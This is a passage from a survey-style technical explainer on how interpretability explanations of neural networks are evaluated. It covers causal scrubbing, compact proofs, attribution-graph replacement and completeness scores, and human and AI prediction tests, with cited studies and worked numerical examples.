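The researchers preferred the last version to the one before it, although it scored lower. Leaving heads unrestricted keeps the score up because the explanation then makes no claim about what those heads do. An explanation that treats the whole network as a single part that produces the output would recover 100%. Comparing two shares therefore also requires comparing how detailed the explanations are. Even the last version was not fully specific, and the researchers tested it only on tokens after which induction tends to help.

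### How a wrong explanation can pass

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested causal scrubbing on small programs whose workings were known. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and the researchers tested an explanation for each of the 24 possible orders. Swapping the first two digits in an explanation correctly made no difference, since their sum is the same either way. Otherwise, the error grew with the number of steps that the explanation got wrong.

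Another program added up several digits and a last number that was always +1 or −1. It then wrongly added 2, so every answer was off by 2. Under the false explanation that the program ignored the last number, scrubbing could replace that number at random. Half the time, the replacement equaled the original and the error stayed at 2. A quarter of the time, +1 became −1 and the error fell to 0. In the remaining quarter, −1 became +1 and the error rose to 4. The average was still 2, so the false explanation recovered 100% of the performance. Looking at the error on each input would expose the problem, because half the errors changed. This kind of cancellation is more likely when the model is often wrong.

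Redwood Research describes other ways to get a misleadingly high score. Scrubbing can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. An explanation can also leave out heads that make the right answer less likely, like the two in GPT-2's name circuit. The performance gained this way can hide the loss from something else the explanation leaves out. One proposed remedy is to let a critic add details to the explanation and see how much the score changes.

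A high score also does not show which steps a part carries out internally. If an explanation describes a part as sorting a list, the explanation will pass no matter which sorting method the part uses. This matters if the methods agree on the test data but not on unfamiliar inputs.

In comments below the original post, one of the method's inventors later admitted they were "pretty confused" about how to interpret the scores, and suggested judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. In another comment, an inventor said the poor scores had persuaded the group to abandon interpretability research a few months later.

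### Compact proofs

Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it is accurate without running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues turned this idea into a test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with about 17 million possible inputs. The transformers were right 99.92% of the time on average.

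The explanation is that the network's single attention head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies the number it attends to. The researchers wrote programs that use this explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the network's weights. Where the explanation doesn't specify a value, the programs assume the worst possible one. This minimum holds even if the explanation is wrong, but a wrong explanation will usually make it low.

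| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Splits the network into separate paths and ignores the order of the numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Uses the whole explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

Proofs that used more of the explanation took much less computation but gave lower guarantees, because the explanation is only approximately true. It leaves out small effects, and a proof has to assume the worst case for them. A better explanation gives a higher guarantee for about the same amount of computation. For example, some proofs assumed that attention depends only on a number's size, and they gave higher guarantees for networks in which this was closer to the truth. Similarly, one refinement relies on knowing which parts of the calculation hardly vary, and removing it cut the guarantee from 70.2% to 34.9%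 with about the same amount of computation.

Small errors can also add up until a guarantee is too weak to be useful. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the network's matrices separately, each error was small, but the worst possible combination of these errors was far larger than the real error. They expect this to be a serious obstacle in networks larger than the ones they studied, which had a single layer and no MLPs.

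*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading any explanation of a network's causal steps, because they measure accuracy and simplicity together. Causal scrubbing has no comparable measure of simplicity.

### Guarantees from rival explanations

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to settle a disagreement about networks trained on groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone. In the main example, a network receives two rearrangements of five objects and has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

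One earlier explanation was that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices, but it did not show how the neurons do the multiplication. A second was that each neuron responds the same way to every rearrangement in certain families, called cosets, and that the network uses these responses to favour answers outside a given family. One such family contains every rearrangement that moves the first object to third place. The second explanation fits many settings of the weights, including some that would make the network perform badly.

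Wu and colleagues found structure that both explanations had missed. The weights contain a small set of points that every rearrangement shuffles among themselves, such as five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. The neurons correspond to pairs of these points. Together, the neurons give each candidate answer a score that depends only on how it differs from the right answer. If a network that worked exactly this way were right on one input, it would therefore be right on every input.

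Their proof follows from this:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer's score is ahead of its closest rival.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than that limit.

They trained 100 networks and compared the results with a proof based on cosets and with running every input.

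| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | Not reported |
| New explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The average guarantee was 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and zero for most of the rest. When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks, they found that 45 did not fit their explanation, for example because some pairs of points had no neuron. The average guarantee for the other 55 was 91.7%. Wu and colleagues learned how much remained unexplained from the failed proofs, since all 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier explanations describe.

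A guarantee of zero doesn't refute the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues accept that it describes real structure and acknowledge that their proof may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions. But they also showed that the earlier evidence for it was weak. Its supporters had altered values inside a network and found effects in line with the explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated those experiments on a network for which the explanation could not be true, and again found effects in line with it.

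### When incompatible explanations pass the same test

Two explanations that contradict each other can also pass the same test. Suppose a network copies a, b and c into three neurons, and its output neuron adds all three in one step. To test whether the network computes (a + b) + c, a researcher can choose the first two neurons as the location of a + b. Copying their values from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 3, 5) gives 4 + 5 + 5 = 14, as predicted. To test a + (b + c), the researcher can choose the last two neurons as the location of b + c. Copying their values between the same runs gives 1 + 5 + 6 = 12, also as predicted. Both explanations reach an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, although the network never computes either intermediate sum.

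*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports the same problem in small trained networks. Its experiments tested only two candidate algorithms, and both had perfect implementations in the same network. In other cases, one algorithm fitted several different sets of internal values. Passing such a test therefore doesn't show that an explanation is the only possible one.

The problem grows when researchers allow more complicated mappings between a network's internal values and the variables in an explanation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) presents the theory behind interchange interventions as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) argues that this theory is not enough, and proves that, under reasonable assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm. Such a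 mapping can perform steps that the network doesn't, then translate the result back into internal values that produce the predicted output.

In practice, most researchers allow only linear mappings, such as rotations, because they believe that networks represent features as directions. Sutter and colleagues object that the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require mappings to be linear. Without that restriction, they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for higher accuracy.

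One reply is that the choice of mapping is part of the claim, and evidence about how networks store information can support it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the issue as a question of which operations on a network can count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. It reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly, but describes small networks that clearly do so when repeating sequences of symbols. Linear mappings are therefore a reasonable default for language models, but someone judging an explanation should expect the researchers to state and defend their choice. Restricting mappings to linear ones also doesn't help with the three-neuron network, since both researchers simply swapped whole neurons, without a complicated mapping.

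*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical inference and report all the explanations that fit the evidence instead of choosing one arbitrarily. They can then look for tests that rule some out. For the three-neuron network, one such test is to compare the first two neurons' values on (4, 5, 6) with their values on (3, 6, 6). The values differ although a + b is 9 in both cases, so the network has not added a and b at that point.

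No swap can distinguish some explanations from each other. A part that holds the repayment carries the same information as one that holds three times the repayment, so copying either part's value from Ben's application into Ana's has the same effect. Swaps therefore can't show whether a lender's network multiplies the repayment by three or divides the income by three. The difference doesn't matter to an applicant, but an engineer who wants to edit the stored value needs to know its scale.

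## Measuring what an attribution graph leaves unexplained

Researchers can form testable hypotheses about what a network's parts compute by using an attribution graph, a diagram of how learned features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Learned features never reproduce the network's activity exactly, so the graph shows the remainder as separate nodes. Readers can therefore measure how much of the influence on the output comes from activity that nobody has interpreted.

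### How researchers build a graph for one prompt

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built attribution graphs for two of Anthropic's language models, a small 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Single neurons make poor nodes because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a transcoder, a substitute for the network's MLPs whose units are learned features. A transcoder is trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs, with a penalty for using many features at once. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had ten million features, with an average of 88 active on each token.

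In a per-layer transcoder, each feature helps reproduce the output of one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can help reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

A network that runs with a transcoder in place of its MLPs is a replacement model. The best one for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, all of which the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Small errors in early layers grow as later layers build on them. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model that corrects these errors:

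1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the factors it uses to rescale its internal values.
2. Find which learned features are active, and calculate the MLP outputs they would produce.
3. At each layer and token, add an error node that supplies the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version.
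4. Hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed, so that each feature's direct effect on a later one is its activation multiplied by a constant.
5. Draw an arrow for each direct effect.

The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model on the input being explained, but this is no evidence for the explanation, because the error nodes add back whatever the replacement fails to reproduce. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for that input, because the error terms are specific to it.

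The finished graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the most likely outputs. The weights of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Error nodes have arrows going out but none coming in, so a reader who traces an influence back to an error node cannot trace it any further.

In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph's three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each passes through features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, then features that promote "DAG". The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns, which the graph does not explain.

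### The replacement score and the completeness score

Two scores measure how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. To calculate them, researchers first ignore the signs of the arrows and convert their sizes into shares, so that the shares entering each node add up to 1. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, give the exact formulas. Let A(v, u) be the share of node v's input that comes from node u. The influence of one node on another through paths of every length is then

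B = A + A² + A³ + …

For an output t,

replacement score = Σ B(t, e)

completeness score = Σ B(t, v) f(v) / Σ B(t, v)

The first sum runs over the prompt's tokens e. The other sums run over the nodes v that receive input, and the output has a weight of 1. The term f(v) is the share of v's input that comes from non-error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence from input to output that passes through no error node. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from non-error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output.

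Suppose an output gets 0.8 of its input from a feature F and 0.2 from an error node. F gets half of its input from a word in the prompt and half from another error node.

| Node | Weight | Share of input from non-error nodes | Weight × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| F | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1.8 | | 1.2 |

The only path without an error node runs from the word through F to the output. It carries 0.8 × 0.5 of the influence, so the replacement score is 0.40. The completeness score is higher, at 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67, because it counts all of the output's input from F as explained, even though half of F's own input is unexplained.

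The completeness and replacement scores move further apart as paths get longer. If every node in a chain gets 80% of its input from non-error nodes, the completeness score is 0.80 however long the chain is, but the replacement score is 0.64 for two steps and 0.41 for four. The replacement score is therefore the better one to use when tracing an output back to the prompt.

Ignoring signs can make an error node look less important than it is. Suppose a feature receives +5 from one feature, −5 from another and +1 from an error node. The first two cancel, so the error node alone accounts for the total of +1. But it supplies only 1/11 of the input by absolute value, so f for this feature is 0.91.

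### Anthropic's scores and the cost of pruning

Ameisen and colleagues give scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". Both transcoders had ten million features.

| Transcoder | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These figures are for one prompt, but cross-layer transcoders also had better average scores on a larger set of prompts. One likely reason is that their graphs have shorter paths. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer one.

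Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may leave out steps the network takes. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph merged into features in the first layer. The per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over several layers, which the cross-layer graph can't show. If the original network works this way, the cross-layer graph is a less faithful account of the steps despite its higher score.

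A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so researchers prune it, keeping only the nodes and arrows that most influence the output. When they recalculate the scores, they count the removed nodes as errors. The next table shows the effect of pruning on a graph for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG".

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
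|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

With 55 nodes, 30% of the weighted input comes from error nodes or from nodes that the researchers removed.

Even a pruned graph takes a long time to read, so researchers group similar features by hand and publish a diagram of the most interesting groups. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these diagrams, which often omit necessary but dull parts, such as features that detect a maths problem. A graph's score therefore may not apply to the diagram drawn from it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) automates the grouping and labelling, which saves work but does not change the underlying graph.

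### Results from late 2026

Other groups have since reported higher scores. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and a small Llama model. But scores from different studies are hard to compare because the models, the prompts and the number of active features differ.

In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues compared four cross-layer transcoders on the same 100 prompts for Qwen3-8B-Base, a larger open model. The transcoders differed in how they limited the number of active features. The table includes the share of variation in the MLP outputs that each transcoder did not reproduce.

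| Limit on active features | Average active per token | Variation missed | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number shared among layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Same fixed number in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Budget shared among layers and tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Penalty for each active feature | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |

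The version that shared a fixed number of features among the layers did best on both scores. It used more features in the middle layers, where MLP outputs are hardest to reproduce, and fewer in the last ones. The version with a penalty left the most variation unexplained but had the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute that score to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more paths around the error nodes.

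A higher score may therefore mean only that more features are active. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) notes that a graph with every neuron as a node would have a replacement score of 1. Like ResNet's published weights, that graph would leave out nothing and be almost impossible to read. A score means little unless it is reported with the number of active features and the amount of pruning.

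Shabalin and Piotrowski's October 2026 study also raises doubts about whether learned features correspond to anything in the network. They examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that many features closely matched a single neuron. In the later layers, these features made up about half of all feature activations, and more in some models.

They then tested the other features on one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B. They measured how small changes to the MLP's input affect its output, and compared this with the transcoder's response on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron-like features alone scored the same, while the other features alone scored only about 0.05. The other features were also less stable. When they trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values, most of the features that appeared in both were neuron-like,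 though in the widest transcoders only about half were. With a million features per transcoder, only about 22,000 appeared in both.

The replacement score doesn't detect this problem, because it counts all influence that passes through a learned feature, whether or not the feature matches part of the original computation. At the sizes researchers usually use, graphs made from neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs made from Google's Gemma Scope transcoders. But after light tuning, a model that kept only its most active neurons matched the original's output probabilities better than the transcoders did. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) had already found that fine-tuning transcoders can bring the replacement model's outputs closer to the original's without raising the replacement score.

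Zhuo and colleagues describe their higher-scoring graphs as "more complete circuits". Their results show that less influence comes from error nodes, but they don't show that the features follow the network's own steps. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results don't refute the claim either, since they mainly studied per-layer transcoders and did only preliminary work on cross-layer ones. They also found that transcoders were clearly better than neurons at recognising specific two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases they tested, the text that most strongly activated the best-matching transcoder feature contained the phrase, compared with almost none for neurons.

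### When error nodes block the trail

A graph's usefulness depends on where its error nodes are as well as how many it has. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled capitals and misspelt words, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the features behind the refusal. They suggest that the transcoder did badly because the prompt was unlike typical text. This is a problem for anyone using graphs to investigate unusual prompts. Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes often prevent researchers from tracing the important circuits.

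In such cases, the error nodes at least show that something is missing. Other omissions don't appear in the graph and don't affect either score.

### How frozen attention can skip the deciding step

One of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts mentions visits to Aunt Sally and later ends with the word "Aunt", which Haiku follows with "Sally". The graph shows strong arrows from the earlier "Sally" to the output, so it correctly identifies the word the model copied. But it doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally" and not some other word. It leaves out the induction step, in which an attention head attends to "Sally" because the word before it, "Aunt", matches the current word.

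The graph leaves out this step because it treats attention patterns as fixed numbers, not nodes. A graph with a single arrow from "Sally" to the output would score 1 on both measures, even though it leaves out the role of the first "Aunt" and the matching process.

Another prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers B. The graph traces this answer to the letter B in the question and to a feature that is active on tokens after "(b)". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, which is what most people would want to know. Ameisen and colleagues found that this problem made their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

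### Inactive features, coarse labels and single prompts

A graph normally includes only active features, but an output can also depend on features that another part of the network has switched off. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar people and facts suppress "can't answer" features. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so they don't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph, but only if they already suspect that it matters.

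The scores also don't depend on the labels people give to features, so a graph would have the same scores if every label were wrong. Ameisen and colleagues checked some labels by running Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. After reading example texts, they had thought that one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. It would therefore be active for 36 + 59 but not for 24 + 11. They expect such mistakes to be worse for features with less clear-cut meanings, such as the many kinds of refusal. Testing whether a feature's description predicts when it is active requires a separate method.

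A label can also make a feature seem more general than it is. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but found no feature that was active on all of them. A label such as "say 'during'" would therefore fit several features, each active in only some contexts.

A graph also covers only one prompt, which is why Lindsey and colleagues call graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. They also warn that transcoders can break up patterns in how a network stores information. Other researchers had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for the same task instead show features that work like entries in a lookup table, each covering certain combinations of numbers. Such features can reproduce the right outputs without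 revealing the overall pattern.

### How closely interventions match

Researchers test whether a graph reflects the original network's steps by changing a feature's activation and checking whether the effects match the graph. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how later features in the original model responded. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence shown in the graphs was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical.

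They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model, and compared how the internal values shifted. One layer later, the directions of the shifts had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised squared error, which is zero for a perfect match, was about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over later layers, especially in the size of the shifts. Larger transcoders produced graphs with better scores, but the directions of their shifts matched the original model's slightly less well.

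Both tests kept the original model's attention patterns fixed, so they can show whether the graph is right about what happens under those patterns, but not what would happen if a change also altered the patterns themselves.

Some experiments on particular prompts gave stronger support. For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has one path for the final digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, which fits separate paths, and the final digit matched that of 9 + 9. But reversing the features for the final 9 produced 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6.

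These experiments are easier to pass than they may seem. The researchers usually changed several features together and chose the range of layers that had the largest effect. The immediate effect of one feature on the next is also almost certain to match the graph, because both come from the same fixed weights. Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, which activates C. Suppressing A will almost certainly weaken B, so checking whether C also weakens is a more useful test of the graph.

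### Adding attention to the graph

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to fill in the missing attention step. They record how much each attention head contributes to each arrow, and then examine why those heads attended where they did. A head's attention score for an earlier token multiplies the current token's query by that token's key, so researchers can divide the score among pairs of features:

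attention score = Σ aᵢ bⱼ wᵢⱼ + remaining terms

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i at the current token, bⱼ is the activation of feature j at the earlier token, and wᵢⱼ measures how strongly the head matches the two features. The remaining terms cover constants and whatever the features do not reproduce.

For the Aunt Sally prompt, this reveals two stages. Some heads first pass information from "Aunt" to "Sally", which activates a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the model reaches the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers tested this by removing the aunt-or-uncle name feature from the keys of 3–10% of the heads. The model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

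For the multiple-choice prompt, the important heads attend to the option whose tokens have "correct answer" features. Experiments that weakened these features on option B and added them to option A or C supported this account. The explanation goes back one step further, but it doesn't show how the model connects 1945 with the end of the war because error nodes hide that part of the computation.

In another case, looking at the heads revealed a difference between two computations that the features alone did not show. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Both times, the features that indicate whether the statement is plausible receive strong input from features on the word "banana", and the differences between these inputs don't explain the different answers. But different heads carry the information, with one set attending to "banana"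 when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. When the researchers replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with learned features extracted from the running total at each layer to keep the number of possible paths manageable. But this change means that effects passing through an MLP are no longer linear and may apply only to the prompt being studied. The method also explains each attention score separately, although how much a head attends to one token depends on its scores for the other tokens too. A full explanation may need to include why the head gave those other tokens less attention, and researchers still have to look for those reasons by hand.

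Several other projects aim to make attention easier to explain. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which heads compare queries and keys into interpretable components. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents graphs from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University that add nodes for attention and list the pairs of features behind each one. The team calls its models "Complete Replacement Models" because they cover attention as well as MLPs, but a graph built from them may still leave some steps unexplained.

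*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrains GPT-2 to use fewer connections between tokens. Across ten pruned graphs, accounting for 90% of an arrow's strength took on average 3.4 times fewer attention heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens than in the ordinary model. This leaves much less attention to explain, but the graphs describe the retrained model, and the original may reach its outputs differently.

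## Testing whether a reader can predict the model from the explanation

The scores for attribution graphs measure how much of a network's activity researchers have accounted for, but not whether readers of a graph learn what the network will do. A more direct test is to give someone an explanation and ask them to predict the model's outputs. Researchers can use this test to compare very different explanations, because it works for heatmaps, rules and paragraphs of text.

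### How the prediction test works

The test has two common forms. In forward simulation, a reader sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, and predicts the model's output for an altered input. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) reverses the second task by asking the reader to find a change to one variable that would give a different output. Ben faces this task when he wants to know how much smaller his loan has to be.

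The score compares readers who have the explanation with readers who don't:

gain = share of correct predictions with the explanation − share without it

The result depends heavily on the test cases. Suppose four new people apply to the invented lender, each earning 3,200. A reader without an explanation tosses a coin and gets half the decisions right on average. Other readers have either the lender's rule or the trend sentence, "The lender tends to approve people with higher incomes and fewer missed payments".

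| Test applicants | Gain from the trend sentence | Gain from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments, and repayments of 1,000, 1,050, 1,100 and 1,200 | 0 points | 50 points |
| Repayments of 1,000, and two applicants have missed two payments | 50 points | 50 points |

In the first test, the lender approves two applicants and refuses two, but the trend sentence gives the reader no reason to predict different decisions for them. In the second, the reader can predict the decisions as well from the trend sentence as from the rule. Anyone who reports a gain in prediction accuracy should therefore say how they chose the test cases.

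### Ruling out lucky guesses

A reader can also score well without understanding the model. If a model usually classifies film reviews correctly, someone who reads the reviews and gives the right answers will usually match it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, combined four safeguards:

- They tested readers on different inputs from the ones they explained. A LIME explanation states the model's predicted probability, so showing it for a test input would give the answer away.
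- They measured how well readers predicted after seeing the same examples without explanations.
- They balanced the inputs the model got right with those it got wrong, so knowing the true answer didn't help.
- They required a prediction for every input, so that an explanation covering only a few easy cases had no advantage.

In one study design, participants first studied examples without explanations and predicted the model's outputs, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, object that people may improve in the second round through practice alone. They used separate groups instead, and hid the explanations during the test so that participants had to apply what they had learned. One group trained with heatmaps unrelated to the model, to check whether highlighting part of a picture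 helps in itself.

AI readers need similar precautions because they can often answer the questions correctly themselves. The instructions in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warn the AI reader that the model it is predicting makes mistakes, so assuming correct answers won't work.

### What people learn from scores, heatmaps and rules

Hase and Bansal asked 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics to predict how neural networks would classify film reviews and census records. The census records were classified by whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation and found only two statistically clear gains in the students' accuracy. LIME scores raised accuracy on the census records by 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%. Explanations that compared an input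 with a similar known case raised accuracy on altered inputs by 10 points, from 63%.

On film reviews, LIME's gain was only 1 point. An explanation that combined four methods received some of the best ratings from students but raised accuracy on the census records by just 0.3 points. The margins of error were mostly around 10 points, so the study could have missed modest benefits. Still, its results do not support the idea that people can tell which explanations help them, and Kulesza and colleagues' music study had already cast doubt on that idea.

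Colin and colleagues tested heatmaps on a much larger scale, with 1,150 participants and three image tasks. The next table shows accuracy averaged over the three sessions of each task.

| Task | No explanation | Integrated Gradients | Best heatmap method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 71.1% | 82.5% |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 83.4% | 85.0% |
| Everyday photographs, half of them misclassified | 59.9% | 58.7% | 60.0% |

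In the first task, the network relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal, and a heatmap can show that. On the everyday photographs, no heatmap method helped. Standard measures of faithfulness didn't predict which methods would be useful. The complexity of a heatmap and the difficulty of telling which feature in the highlighted area mattered were better predictors of failure. This fits Rudin's complaint that a heatmap can show which part of an image a network uses without showing how the network uses it.

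Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, isolated this missing step. They showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley, and a heatmap marked that stretch. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback. For some groups, the researchers shifted the heatmap so it covered only part of the right stretch.

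| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy | Participants who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. Even a perfectly placed heatmap showed participants which part of the curve the AI used but not how the AI used it, and many never worked that out. In the group with perfect heatmaps, 23 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 curves correctly, but only 12 of them could state the rule. Of the other 11, nine described a wrong pattern and two described none, which may be partly because a pattern in an abstract curve is hard to put into words.

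The study had no group without heatmaps, so the 69% accuracy doesn't show how much the heatmaps helped. People's confidence was again a poor guide to their understanding. In the group with the least accurate heatmaps, 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

A complete explanation doesn't guarantee good predictions either. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people full sets of rules for recommending food or medicine to imaginary aliens, about whom nobody has prior knowledge. The 367 people in the analysis, who had all passed a practice round, were less accurate at saying whether a changed input would change the verdict on a recommendation than at working out a recommendation directly. Each additional concept in the rules added about six seconds to their response times, and each additional line added about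 one second. A low score on a prediction test may therefore mean that an explanation is hard to use, even if it leaves nothing out.

### Scoring descriptions of neurons and learned features

Researchers apply the same idea to the short descriptions that make attribution graphs readable, such as "names of dog breeds". Here the reader has to predict the activity of one internal part instead of the model's output. OpenAI introduced an automated version in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron was strongly active and wrote a description of what they had in common. It then received only the description and some other text, and estimated how active the neuron would be at each token. The simulation score is the correlation between the estimates sᵢ and the real activations aᵢ:

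simulation score = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √( Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ (aᵢ − ā)² )

Here s̄ and ā are the averages. A score of 1 means the estimates rise and fall exactly in line with the real activations, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a little over 1,000 had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

A description can fit a feature's strongest activations but miss the weaker ones. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on names of dog breeds, 6 on names of farm animals, and 0 on everything else. The passages with the strongest activations mention only dogs, so the description is "names of dog breeds", and it scores 1 on those passages. Now take ten words from a story about a farm, of which one names a dog breed, five name farm animals, and four name neither. The reader estimates 10 for the breed and 0 for the other nine words, and the score falls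 to 0.58. Someone who checked only the strongest activations would not discover that the feature also responds to farm animals. Ameisen and colleagues made a similar mistake when they took a feature for sums of 6 and 9 to represent all sums ending in 5.

A description can also be too broad. "Names of animals" covers every word that activates this feature, but it wrongly includes cats and parrots. It would still get a perfect score on a test that measures only how many of the active words fit the description, and so would "words". In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested scoring methods for this kind of problem. They added many inputs to the set that counted as examples of a concept, or removed many from it, and found that many common scores hardly changed.

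In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extracted features from untrained networks with random weights and scored automatically written descriptions of those features. The scores were similar to those for trained networks. A good score therefore shows that a description accurately states when a feature is active, but not that the feature contributes to anything the network has learned to do.

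### Predicting behaviour from feature descriptions

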